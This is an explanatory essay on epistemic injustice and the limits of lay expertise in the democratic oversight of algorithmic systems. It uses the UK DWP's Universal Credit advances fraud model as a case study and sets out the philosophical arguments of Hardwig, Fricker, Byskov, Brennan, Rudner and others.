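# Epistemic injustice and unequal expertise as barriers to democratic oversight of technology

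## What public oversight of technology asks of people who are not experts

Democratic oversight of technology is the public's power to question, judge and change how governments and companies use a technology, either directly or through representatives. It can include questions in parliament, lawsuits, newspaper investigations and citizens' panels. People differ widely in what they know about technology, how much of it they are allowed to see and how readily others believe them. Philosophers and social scientists ask when these differences are unjust, and how far people without technical training can oversee technical systems despite them.

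Suppose someone in Britain has just claimed Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, and asks for an advance to cover the weeks before the first payment. A machine-learning model marks the request as a high fraud risk, and a member of staff reviews it. The claimant wants to know whether the model works well.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the ministry that pays benefits, uses a model to estimate the probability that a request for a Universal Credit advance is fraudulent. It trained the model on the outcomes of earlier requests. In an official record from December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP says the model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random sample. An employee decides every request that the model flags, and claimants can appeal. DWP withholds the model's architecture, its training data and the scale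 of its use, citing the law enforcement exemption in freedom of information law. A claimant trying to assess the model can therefore start from the threefold figure, but that figure comes from the ministry that runs the model.

This claimant is probably a lay person, meaning someone without specialist training in the technical matter at hand. The label depends on the subject, so an engineer who built a fraud model may well be a lay person about benefits law. People also gain relevant knowledge by living or working with a problem, without any credentials, and social scientists call this lay expertise. For example, someone who has claimed benefits for years may know which question on the form honest people misread.

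The claimant also faces more than a model. An algorithmic system is the data, model, decision rule, staff and procedures that together produce a decision about people. The advances model only outputs a probability. Somebody chose the probability that counts as high risk, and somebody else reads the file and refuses the money. Any part of the system could cause a wrong refusal, so even a perfectly accurate model would not rule one out.

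### Why even experts take things on trust

Nobody can check most of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig gave examples from his own beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct. He wrote that he had lost a desperate struggle with freshman calculus and might never be able to obtain the evidence for relativity, however long he tried. Epistemic dependence means having to believe something on another person's word because one cannot check it.

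Hardwig argued that believing a claim on an expert's word can be perfectly rational. The expert has investigated the claim and has good reasons to believe it. A lay person has not investigated it, may never be able to, and may not even understand the expert's reasons. But the lay person can have good reasons to believe that the expert's reasons are good, for instance because the expert has plainly done the necessary work. Trusting the expert adds no evidence for the claim itself, so a sound chain of trust has to end in somebody who holds that evidence. Hardwig still counts the lay person's belief as rational, because denying this leads to a paradox in which people become less rational as their society learns more, since each of them can check a smaller share of what is known.

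Hardwig defines an expert as someone who has carried out sustained and systematic inquiry into the matter. The definition does not require experts to be right. If it did, people would often have to know the truth already to identify the experts.

Experts depend on one another in the same way throughout their work. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper on short-lived "charmed" particles, with 99 authors. Around 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. The team then split into five groups and measured 300,000 interesting events, of which 47 counted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in their own paper was produced. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Hardwig concluded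 that an expert is an expert partly because he "so often takes the role of the layman within his own field."

A citizen who cannot personally vouch for a fraud model has no special failing, since 99 physicists cannot personally vouch for one short paper. Depending on others is not in itself a defect in a citizen or a democracy. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, though, that thinking for oneself remains a fitting ideal for experts in their own field. This is consistent with Hardwig's point about chains, because if everyone in a chain defers, nobody in it has the evidence.

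Hardwig also reached a conclusion much less comfortable for democrats, that a rational lay person should usually not make up their own mind where expert opinion exists. He argued that lay people can raise objections, but only experts can judge whether an objection is any good. Applied strictly, this would leave the claimant little to do except accept the multiple of three.

Two limits in Hardwig's own text leave lay people more room than that. He confined the argument to claims for which there is evidence, such as how many frauds the model catches. Whether catching them justifies making honest people wait for their money is partly a question of what matters more, which evidence about fraud cannot settle. He also allowed that a lay person may rationally refuse to defer when the expert has an interest in the outcome, acts in bad faith or covers for colleagues. He thought such suspicions carry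 more weight from lay people than from fellow experts, who can test the argument itself and so need not care as much about the motives behind it. DWP built the model, runs it and assesses it, which is a decent reason to want somebody else to look, though it does not show that DWP's assessment is wrong.

### Knowledge against involvement

Governments have relied more on specialists as their problems have become more complicated, and over the same decades people have asked for more of a say. Expert advice is valuable when it is specialised and independent, whereas participation is democratic when it is equal and includes the people a decision affects. Political scientists call this conflict the epistemic-democratic tension. At first sight, it leaves a poor choice between badly informed popular decisions and well-informed decisions by an elite. Direct collaboration between experts and the public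 does not remove the tension, because the people who know more tend to end up with more power.

Some theorists would accept rule by a well-informed elite, or at least give better-informed citizens more political weight. The political philosopher Lisa Herzog rejects this. In her view, democracy expresses the equal moral status of citizens, and she sees no reason to think that real democracies handle knowledge badly enough to justify abandoning democracy. Citizens who know little about a policy can use rules of thumb or rely on organisations, such as unions, that follow it for them. She asks whether a society maintains its "epistemic infrastructures", such as schools that teach how democracy works and media that report even-handedly.

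This moves part of the burden off the individual, which seems right. A claimant doesn't have to audit a fraud model alone if a charity, a journalist or a member of parliament can do some of the work. But the claimant then depends on the charity, and the arrangement works only if what claimants know reaches the charity and the charity's findings reach people who can act on them.

### Four things a lay person may lack

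A lay person who wants to question the advances model may lack expertise, information, concepts or credibility. Treating all of these as public ignorance does harm, because a remedy for one can be useless for another.

Expertise is the trained ability to make sense of evidence, in this case through knowledge of statistics and machine learning. Information is the evidence itself. A professor of statistics who lost her job and claimed Universal Credit would have ample expertise but no access to the training data. Some information does not exist. When the ministry assessed the model's fairness in July 2025, in a document also titled DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), it could test only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. Too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional questions on matters such as race and religion.

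People need concepts to recognise what is happening to them. A claimant who does not know that a computer can score a request by its similarity to past cases will blame a slow payment on a busy office. People also need credibility, which means that others are willing to believe them. A claimant might understand the scoring model, have the documents and describe the harm precisely, and still get nowhere because an official assumes that people on benefits lie. When someone lacks concepts or credibility because of prejudice or unfair exclusion, philosophers call this epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower.

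*Civic Participation in the Datafied Society* (Hintz, Dencik and colleagues, 2023) gives some grounds for doubting that the usual prescription, teaching people more about data, addresses the root of the problem. The researchers interviewed 64 people from government, oversight bodies, civil society groups and technical development, reviewed the literature and held a workshop. They concluded that ordinary people can understand and decide questions about data systems, so complexity is not what shuts them out of those decisions. The interviewees were mostly professionals, so this is indirect evidence about what ordinary people can do. The study is better evidence about institutions. It found that British local authorities mostly did not consult the public on data systems, and that the predominant view was that they had no need to.

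### From a harm to a changed decision

Lay scrutiny of an algorithmic system takes several steps. Someone has to notice a harm and name it, know enough to question the system, obtain information about it, and weigh what experts say. They then have to find people who believe them, take part in a forum where the matter is discussed, and influence the outcome. Real cases don't follow this order strictly, and different people can take different steps. The advances model shows how much can go wrong in this process.

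The model's involvement is hard even to notice. DWP does not tell the employee who checks a request that the model sent it, so the employee cannot tell the claimant. DWP has a respectable reason for mixing in randomly chosen requests and hiding the risk score, which is to keep the score from influencing the employee's judgment. An honest claimant whose request goes through typically sees only a payment one day later than it would otherwise have been, and other fraud checks cause the same delay. Outsiders learned of the machine-learning trial from DWP's annual accounts, as the legal charity Public Law Project reported in *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* (2022).

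Knowing enough to question the model takes less mathematics than one might fear. Suppose one request in a hundred is fraudulent. A hundred random checks would then find one fraud, and a hundred checks chosen by a model three times as good would find three, along with 97 honest people. If ten in a hundred are fraudulent, the same model finds 30 frauds and 70 honest people. The multiple is three either way. A claimant who asks "three times what?" has asked a good technical question, and a second good one is who decides that a flagged request was fraudulent. (The answer is the employee. DWP counts a flag as correct when the employee refuses payment, so any mistakes the staff make go into the score.)

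Getting answers takes longer. Computing's *AI bias uncovered in UK welfare system* reports that an internal fairness analysis became public only through a freedom of information request. In December 2025 DWP told a parliamentary committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by flagging around 7,000 requests for advances that staff then refused. The department had paid 1.4 million advances in the latest financial year alone. It also said that its improved controls as a whole had indirectly prevented far more fraud. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* called DWP's figures the first made public on the model's measurable impact. They came more than three years after the accounts had revealed the trial.

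Elected representatives do not always do better. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year, what share investigators had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the ministry replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave none of those figures. That may well be accurate on a narrow reading, since the advances model sends requests to an employee for review before payment. But Spencer had asked about referrals for investigation, so his question did not cover the model, and an MP without a specialist to consult could easily take the reply to mean that no such model exists. The following month IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the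 ministry was testing an AI model to select claims for review.

People who are not experts also have to weigh the evidence. In its fairness assessment, DWP saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running. It also found that the model flagged some age groups more often than the comparison group, although staff confirmed fewer of those flags as fraud, and that it flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff refused both at the same rate. It promised to retrain the model. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, declared itself satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. It based this on classified material that it could not publish. The two findings are compatible, since a model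 can flag one group more often through other inputs that are correlated with nationality. For the claimant, this adds a link to Hardwig's chain, because she can believe that the watchdog has good reasons to believe that the ministry has good reasons. That is worth something, but it gives her nothing she could use to argue back.

A forum helps only to the extent that it has power. Hintz and colleagues use a scale from the political theorist Carole Pateman. In "pseudo participation", people take part but have no power over the decision. In "partial participation", they can influence it, and in "full participation", every member has equal power over the outcome. The citizens' juries on data and AI that Hintz and colleagues studied, in which small groups hear evidence and make recommendations, did not give participants actual decision-making power.

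Failure at one step can undo success at all the others. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes how the ministry repeatedly reviewed a 64-year-old woman in Bristol under its Targeted Case Review scheme. According to *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), millions of claimants will go through such reviews in the coming years. Nothing indicates that a model selected the Bristol woman. She had noticed the harm and could describe it exactly, and her doctor had told the ministry that she believed the reviews were damaging her mental health. An independent examiner upheld her complaint, and the ministry opened a new review less than three months after the last one had ended. It apologised, restarted that review in March 2026 and began another in November.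 The ministry did not tell her that the reviews of her claim would stop until the examiner had upheld a second complaint, and by then she no longer trusted it to keep its word.

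## When unequal knowledge is an injustice

The Universal Credit claimant knows less about the fraud model than the people who run it, but they do not wrong her merely by knowing more about statistics. Philosophers who consider some gaps in knowledge unjust disagree about whether the injustice requires prejudice or whether an unfair distribution of knowledge is enough.

### Disbelief and missing words

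Most of the debate starts from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Testimonial Injustice* (2007), which defines one way of wronging a person as a knower. A speaker suffers testimonial injustice when a hearer's prejudice gives her a credibility deficit, meaning that he believes her less than the evidence for her reliability warrants. Fricker is most concerned with prejudice about the speaker's social identity, such as her race, class or sex.

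Fricker's main example is the trial of Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, set in Alabama in 1935. Robinson, a young black man, is accused of raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. Whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a boyhood accident. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. Fricker insists that the jurors sincerely disbelieve Robinson, because prejudice has distorted their judgement of who is telling the truth. When the prosecutor asks why he did Mayella's chores for nothing, Robinson answers honestly that he felt sorry for her. The jurors find it unacceptable for a black man to pity a white woman, and they trust him less as a result.

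Fricker calls this injustice systematic because the same prejudice also exposes Robinson to economic, legal and political wrongs. She contrasts it with a panel of journal referees who are dogmatically hostile to one research method and discount every paper that uses it. Researchers who submit such papers suffer a real testimonial injustice, and it may wreck their careers, but the prejudice does not affect them outside their work.

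Fricker requires prejudice for testimonial injustice because people misjudge one another constantly, and she does not want every misjudgement to count. She imagines an ethicist who looks up a new acquaintance online, finds his name under medical sciences and takes him for a doctor. When he criticises a theory in ethics, the ethicist gives his opinion little weight. He is actually an ethicist employed in a medical department. He suffers a credibility deficit, but Fricker does not call it testimonial injustice, because the ethicist has only made an unlucky mistake. Fricker holds to this even if the web search was hopelessly careless, since a stupid mistake does not insult the man as a knower. She admits that the point is largely terminological, and that others may prefer to call innocent error a weak form of testimonial injustice.

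An official may disbelieve a benefits claimant because a colleague typed the wrong date into her file, or because he thinks people on benefits lie. She loses the same money either way. Correcting the date fixes the mistake, but an official who thinks claimants lie will find another reason to doubt her.

Fricker calls the other main kind of epistemic injustice hermeneutical, or "to do with interpretation". People suffer it when they cannot understand or communicate an important part of their experience because unfair exclusion has left a gap in shared concepts. Journalism, politics, law and academic work produce many of those concepts, so a group that is poorly represented in these professions has little chance to fill the gap.

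The standard example is Carmita Wood, who worked in Cornell University's nuclear physics department in the 1970s. A professor there kept brushing against her breasts while reaching for papers, and the stress made her ill. She quit and applied for unemployment benefit. When an official asked why she had left, she could only say that her reasons were personal, and she was denied the benefit. The term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist. Wood went to a group of feminists at Cornell, who found that they all had similar stories and coined the term.

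Fricker held that Wood could not make proper sense of the experience even to herself. Later philosophers doubt this, because she would hardly have gone to feminist activists for help if she had no idea what was wrong. Few dispute that she could not get the official to understand, which could have happened even if he had nothing against her. No particular person commits a hermeneutical injustice, which makes it hard to complain about.

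### Five conditions for calling it unjust

Morten Byskov's *What Makes Epistemic Injustice an “Injustice”?* (2020) offers a checklist for less obvious cases. Byskov draws two conditions from Fricker's work and adds three of his own.

He starts with disadvantage, which requires that the person lose something, either in her standing as a knower or in her social and economic position, and that the loss wrong her. A man who harasses a colleague also lacks the concept of sexual harassment, but he benefits from that gap. An honest claimant who is flagged loses little by waiting an extra day, but one whom staff wrongly refuse may go without the money for weeks.

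Byskov's examples of prejudice include a recruiter who believes that Muslims are unqualified and another who has learned from a test that he unconsciously filters out Muslim names and does nothing about it. A statistical model has no beliefs about anybody, so in an algorithmic system one has to look for prejudice among the people involved: the employee who reads the file, whoever chose the training data, or managers who learn of a skew and leave it alone. The age skew in the advances model doesn't prove prejudice by itself. DWP promised to retrain the model, and if it keeps that promise, it will have done roughly what Byskov asks of the second recruiter.

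The person must also have a stake in the decision. Byskov may ignore his neighbour's tips on filling in a tax return, even if the neighbour is an accountant, but he is less free to do so if he owes the neighbour money and a botched return would stop him repaying it. A Universal Credit claimant obviously meets this condition. A computer scientist with no connection to the benefit does not, so she suffers no injustice when DWP ignores her criticism of its model, though DWP may be foolish to ignore it.

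Relevant knowledge is a harder condition for a lay person to meet. Airline passengers have a deep interest in a safe flight, but they should not have a say in how to fly the plane. Defenders of expert control could say the same about claimants and fraud models, and they would usually be right about the choice of learning algorithm. But running a benefit involves many other decisions, and claimants know how the form reads to someone in a hurry and what a missing payment does to a household. An official who dismisses this, unlike a pilot who ignores a passenger's views on flap settings, is ignoring relevant knowledge. Byskov also allows an exception to the condition, because people can suffer from lacking knowledge. If a society ignores what some of its black members report about discrimination, other black members may never realise that an institution is holding them back.

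Byskov's remaining condition is that the person already suffers from other social injustices, such as racism or poverty. He argues that an Ivy League graduate who for once is not believed suffers no epistemic injustice, since he still enjoys more credibility than most people. Many benefit claimants meet this condition, though a banker between jobs might not. Fricker's account handles the banker better. If an official assumed he was lying because he was on benefits, she could call that an injustice while still saying it matters less than one that a person faces in every part of life.

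Byskov requires at least two of the five conditions and treats severity as a matter of degree, with existing social injustice counting for more than relevant knowledge. Taken literally, two conditions are too few, because a poor claimant with a stake in the outcome may raise a plainly mistaken objection, and an official who hears her out and rejects it does her no wrong. Byskov says that a stake without relevant knowledge is not enough, so meeting two conditions is better treated as necessary than as sufficient. All five conditions hold when staff assume that claimants lie and so refuse an honest claimant in poverty without considering her correct explanation.

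### Fair shares of knowledge

One of Fricker's examples does not fit easily with her emphasis on missing concepts. In the late 1960s, Wendy Sanford first heard about postnatal depression in a women's discussion group. Within 45 minutes she realised that she had been blaming herself for something that was not a personal failing. Doctors already knew about the condition, but the knowledge had not reached her.

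The philosopher David Coady argued in 2010 that an unfair distribution of knowledge is an epistemic injustice in its own right. Philosophers now use the term "distributive epistemic injustice" for cases where people receive less than their fair share of goods such as information, education and expert advice. Fricker accepted the category and relabelled her own two kinds of epistemic injustice "discriminatory". Discriminatory injustice can lead to distributive injustice. Bai argues in *Epistemic Injustice and Scientific Knowledge Distribution* that discrimination in how scientific knowledge spreads results in an unfair distribution of it.

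Coady later argued that people can also have too small a share of credibility, as they can of other goods. Fricker had denied this. She argued that wealth can run short, which creates a puzzle about who should get how much, but that a hearer can believe any number of people and need only match belief to the evidence each time. Coady and others reply that credibility becomes scarce when two people contradict each other, because believing one means doubting the other. Miller and Pinto, in *Epistemic Equality*, find this convincing. Fricker's main example supports them, since she describes Robinson's trial as a "zero-sum contest" between his word and a white girl's. British sub-postmasters faced a similar contest when their word stood against the records of the Post Office's Horizon computer system.

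Many theorists, following the political philosopher John Rawls, define a fair share of knowledge in terms of resources, and call for decent schooling, internet access or public libraries. Mudd and Bobadilla, in *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice*, object that such resources do little for people whose circumstances prevent them from using them. They measure justice by capabilities, the economist Amartya Sen's term for a person's real freedom to do or be something. They argue that everyone should have the capabilities needed for "minimal epistemic agency", a basic ability to pursue ends such as knowledge, understanding and credibility.

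Mudd and Bobadilla think that Fricker focuses too much on what people contribute to shared knowledge. People also need to draw on it, which takes the ability to look for information, weigh evidence, ask for advice and tell good sources from bad. They have to develop these abilities before anyone can obstruct their use, so schooling and poverty are part of the subject. A company that spreads doubt about the dangers of its product can also leave people unjustly ignorant without being prejudiced against them. Even if DWP published everything about the advances model, a claimant who reads poorly and has nobody to ask would be no better able to question it.

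The weak point is the threshold of minimal agency, because Mudd and Bobadilla leave its content to public debate. Other theorists' proposals range from the information people need to survive and develop to the far greater knowledge they need to deliberate about the common good. An unequal society may well set the threshold to suit its better-informed members. Mudd and Bobadilla reply that any standard of justice needs broad public support, that public debate is the best source of that support, and that even unequal societies have ways of widening the debate. The reply is fair, but it leaves people below the threshold relying on a debate in which they are the least able to take part. Above the threshold, the principle gives no reason to object to inequality, such as the gap between a capable citizen and a machine-learning specialist, although other principles might.

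Miller and Pinto instead want to share out participation in, and influence over, the process by which a community decides what counts as knowledge. They accept the principle of admitting people according to their expertise, but doubt that anyone can turn it into a workable test, and they think credentials make a bad one. On a new subject, people dispute who the experts are, and it takes expertise to settle the dispute. Credentials also exclude people who learned by working. Radiologists studying fallout from Chernobyl, for example, dismissed what sheep farmers knew about local soil and grazing. Credentials don't keep experts honest either. In a survey for the journal *Nature*, 15.5 percent of scientists admitted to changing the design, methodology or results of a study under pressure from a funder.

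Miller and Pinto would therefore have the credited experts work as equals with members of disempowered groups, people with relevant experience but no credentials, and people with a stake in the result. For example, psychiatrists drafting a diagnostic manual would work with patients. A review of the advances model along these lines would need statisticians, claimants, welfare advisers and perhaps the staff who check flagged requests.

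They argue that this would improve the knowledge as well as the fairness. Outsiders think of explanations that insiders have missed, and a theory that has beaten more rivals is less likely to be true by luck. They disagree here with Hardwig, who left experts to judge objections. Experts judge by the standards of their field, and sometimes the objection is to those standards.

Miller and Pinto prefer to err on the side of inclusion, even at the risk of letting in cranks. They point to American AIDS activists who learned enough to join the committees of the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, and to change how it tested drugs. Once inside, the activists stopped rejecting clinical methods outright. But they were mostly educated, middle-class white men, and most patient advocacy groups represent the interests of drug companies. Miller and Pinto concede that neither problem has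 an easy solution. This is a serious gap in a scheme for including the disempowered, because the people who find it easiest to join a committee may be the ones who needed the least help.

Miller and Pinto also disagree with Fricker about accurate stereotypes. For Fricker, customers who distrust an honest used-car salesman because of a reliable stereotype do him no testimonial injustice; he is just unlucky. Miller and Pinto argue that refusing gay men's blood would be wrong even if statistics did show a higher HIV risk among them, because the refusal demeans a vulnerable group and comes from people with power over it. By that standard, making a profiling algorithm more accurate would not be enough to make it just. People who need transfusions might answer that their safety matters too, and Miller and Pinto do not explain how to weigh it against the insult.

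### Is the gap itself unjust?

Some people would say most of this worry is misplaced, because the gap between lay people and experts is a harmless division of labour. If some people study fraud detection while others study nursing, everyone gets better fraud detection and better nursing, though the two groups don't understand each other's work. Hardwig's physicists had the same gaps in understanding within a single experiment. Closing the gap between lay people and experts would take everyone years and destroy the specialisation that produced the knowledge. Nobody wrongs nurses by not teaching them machine learning, or engineers by not teaching them to insert a cannula.

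This argument is right about skill, and Fricker and the distributive theorists can agree with it, but it leaves out the terms on which people depend on one another. An engineer in hospital can ask for an explanation and seek a second opinion. A nurse who claims Universal Credit depends on a ministry that keeps its model secret, and she cannot claim the benefit from anyone else. Dividing labour does little harm as long as the people who depend on a specialist can get someone competent to check the work.

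Theorists who attribute the injustice to unfair access can explain what is wrong here without accusing anyone of prejudice, but they still have to say which limits on access are unfair. There may be a good reason to keep a fraud model secret, since publishing how it works could help fraudsters evade it. It might be fair to give an independent examiner access to the model without making it public. Unfair access also does not explain every injustice. Even if DWP gave the unemployed professor of statistics all its data, an official who assumes that claimants lie would still disbelieve her.

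Confining epistemic injustice to prejudice, whether in what people believe or in whose experience shapes shared concepts, makes the term more precise. It picks out a distinctive insult and stops people from calling all ignorance an injustice. But it also oddly implies that smokers whom a tobacco company deliberately misled suffered no epistemic injustice, so long as the company did not care what race or class they were. Fricker no longer limits the term to prejudice.

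The best view, then, is that unequal expertise is not unjust in itself but becomes so when people lack, for no good reason, the information or abilities they need to question decisions about them. Prejudice is a separate source of injustice, and it can wrong even people who have the information and abilities they need.

### Measuring the shortfall

If these injustices leave people with less than they should have, perhaps somebody can measure how much less. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose a way to do it. Auditors of algorithms usually compare error rates or approval rates between groups. Quaresmini and colleagues would instead measure how far people's actual situation falls short of an ideal:

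$$\Delta = |I^* - I|$$

Here $I^*$ is the ideal level of some epistemic good and $I$ is the actual level. For testimonial injustice, the ideal is the speaker's reliability and the actual level is the credibility others give her. Suppose 90 percent of what a claimant tells DWP is true, and officials treat her statements as if only 60 percent were. The shortfall is $|0.9 - 0.6| = 0.3$. The researchers define similar gaps for twelve kinds of epistemic injustice, including one for what people keep to themselves because they expect a hostile hearing.

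They then ask how a good is spread across a population, using indices that economists developed for income. The best known is the Gini index, which is zero when everyone has the same amount. For example, officials might credit two of four equally truthful claimants at 0.9 and the other two at 0.3. The average difference between two claimants drawn at random, allowing the same person twice, is 0.3. Dividing that by 1.2, which is twice the average credibility, gives a Gini index of 0.25. If officials then credit all four at 0.3, the index falls to zero because they disbelieve everyone equally. Anyone who reports such an index should therefore include the shortfalls in credibility.

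Different indices can also move in different directions. Quaresmini and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 users in two equal groups, where the platform amplified the influence of either one group or a random half of the users. Random amplification made attention more unequal overall. Amplifying one group raised overall inequality less but aligned attention much more closely with group membership. The simulation shows that the indices can be used to distinguish these patterns, but it is not evidence about any real platform.

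A shortfall of 0.3 does not show why officials doubt the claimant. A mistyped date or contempt for people on benefits could produce it, but only contempt would make it an injustice in Fricker's sense. Quaresmini and colleagues accept that their measure does not fully capture the wrong, and they warn that a poor proxy can hide the harm an auditor is looking for. For example, an auditor cannot observe a claimant's reliability directly and might estimate it from the staff's own decisions. If staff accept two thirds of her true statements and none of her false ones, the auditor will estimate her reliability at 0.6, the same as the credibility staff gave her, and will measure a shortfall of zero.

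## How much citizens need to know to oversee technology

If it is unjust to deprive people of the knowledge they need to question decisions about them, an account of that injustice has to specify how much knowledge they need. A pessimist might answer that most people will never know enough, and that specialists should therefore oversee technology.

### The case for leaving it to experts

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan compares voters to jurors. He imagines a jury that ignores the trial and convicts the defendant, another that reasons from wishful thinking and conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts the defendant for being Muslim. Brennan holds that the state may not enforce any of these verdicts, even one that happens to be correct. A doctor who prescribed a drug on a witchdoctor's advice would also do wrong, even if it turned out to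 be the right drug.

Brennan generalises this into a "competence principle". Under this principle, when a decision takes away people's life, liberty or property by force, or significantly changes their prospects, justice requires competent and morally reasonable people to make it in a competent and reasonable way. Governments constantly make such decisions, and citizens can't opt out, so Brennan applies the principle to officials, judges and ministers, and then to the voters who choose the government. He would give the vote only to citizens who can show basic competence, for instance by passing an exam. This is a moderate form of "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable.

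Brennan was writing about elections, whereas the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich writes about AI. His paper *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) opposes calls for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI. He thinks these calls rest on weak grounds, because AI never has a pervasive effect on people's lives by itself, but always works inside an institution, such as a ministry, that already had the relevant power. He also argues that broad participation would duplicate existing government, require time, money and connections that the worst-off lack, be morally short-sighted, and create new moral problems. Finally, he thinks it would be the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt these calls, such as discriminatory hiring software, because a majority can outvote the people the software harms.

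Together, these points make a serious argument for leaving the oversight of a system such as DWP's advances model to experts:

1. When the state imposes a high-stakes decision on people who cannot opt out, competent people must make it, and make it competently.
2. Judging an algorithmic system competently takes technical knowledge that most citizens lack.
3. Most citizens could acquire that knowledge only with great effort, and the people whom the system affects most can least afford the effort.
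4. Elected governments, courts and regulators already give citizens indirect control over the experts.
5. Therefore, citizens should leave the oversight of algorithmic systems to experts who answer to those institutions.

Neither author argues for exactly this. Himmelreich wants to make administrative and executive bodies more democratic rather than leave them alone. But even supporters of participation accept parts of the argument. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participatory AI, grants that participation is a poor way to settle matters that belong to democratic institutions and the law, and that coercive law enforcement needs a stronger kind of legitimacy than participation provides.

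The argument is strongest when the public dislikes the people a system judges. In a referendum on how aggressively to look for benefit fraud, many voters might choose the harshest option out of contempt for claimants, much like Brennan's third jury. Claimants might be safer if the decision were made by a statistician who was indifferent to them.

But premise 1 also supports the other side. Since Brennan applies his principle to officials, a claimant has a right to a competent fraud check, and she can hardly know whether she is getting one unless someone outside the ministry examines it. Premise 4 is also doubtful in this case, because the MP who asked the ministry about its models in October 2026 got none of the figures he wanted. Most replies to the argument, however, are about premise 2 and how much of oversight is technical.

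### Aims for citizens, means for experts

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano agrees that voters don't know enough to choose policies. To find the best means to an end, they would have to become experts in sociology, economics and political science. But he thinks ordinary people can deliberate well about what their government should aim for, so he would have citizens choose the aims and leave the means to legislators. Leaving the means to others need not take away citizens' authority, just as a taxi passenger who can't drive still decides where to go. In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), Christiano considers how experts can contribute without undermining citizens' equality.

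*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a more detailed division of labour for the AI systems that cities use. Residents would set the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and experts would work within them. Including risks matters because aims alone leave much undecided. Nearly everyone wants the state to catch benefit fraud and to pay honest claimants promptly. These aims conflict, and the people who build and run a fraud model have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

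Suppose a ministry receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Its model gives each claim a risk score, and somebody has to choose the score above which staff investigate. A lower threshold is stricter because it flags more claims.

| Setting | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest people flagged | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,800 | 200 | 9,800 | 90.0% |
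| Lenient | 1,200 | 800 | 1,960 | 97.2% |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 98.0% |

The strict setting catches 600 more frauds than the lenient one but flags 7,840 more honest people, about 13 for each extra fraud. Technical facts can't settle whether catching the extra frauds justifies flagging those people. Flagging nobody would classify the most claims correctly, but choosing a setting by its accuracy is also a value judgement, because it means treating a missed fraud and a wrongly flagged person as equally bad. Probably neither the ministry nor the claimants would accept that judgement.

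To choose between the settings, a citizen needs to know what happens to people after the model flags them, but she doesn't need to understand how the model calculates a score. If a flagged person merely waits an extra day, honest people wait a total of 13 days for each extra fraud caught, which many citizens might tolerate. If staff also wrongly refuse one in ten of the honest people they investigate, there are 1.3 wrongful refusals for each extra fraud caught, and some of the people refused will struggle to buy food.

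### Value judgements inside the technical work

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that the same problem arises throughout science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. The worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence needs to be. One should be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

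Critics replied that scientists could avoid such judgements by reporting only probabilities and letting others decide how to act on them. A fraud model seems to do this, since it outputs a score and a minister could choose the threshold after a public debate. Rudner had anticipated the reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, considers the criticism of Rudner fair but argues that scientists who advise governments still cannot avoid making value judgements, for deep practical reasons.

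The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the point to earlier stages of research, such as deciding how to classify an ambiguous specimen. Fraud models involve similar decisions. Somebody at DWP decided that a refusal by staff was good enough evidence of fraud, and somebody decided that the ministry's test results justified only "minimal concerns" about discrimination. A person with the same data and statistical training who cared more about wrongful suspicion might have set a different standard of evidence in both cases.

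This weakens the simple version of the division of labour, because experts still make choices about values after citizens have set the aims. But it hardly shows that citizens need to become experts, because organisations like the unions Herzog mentions can find the choices that matter and describe their consequences in ordinary language. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann, in *How to really democratize AI*, gives much of this work to journalists and activists, who need not be technical experts themselves. She mentions software from the American company Palantir that police in several German states use under bland local names, "HessenData" in Hesse and "VeRA" in Bavaria. Citizens cannot object to such systems if they have never heard of them, and finding out who supplies them requires persistence more than mathematical skill.

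A large system contains thousands of such choices, and no public could debate them all, as defenders of expert rule can still point out. This is a good reason to reserve public debate for the choices that affect people most. Not everyone has to take part, either. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that democratic governance of AI can work without everyone being interested all the time. It also cites citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people have heard from experts and then reached informed decisions on similarly complex problems.

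### "Who made you boss?"

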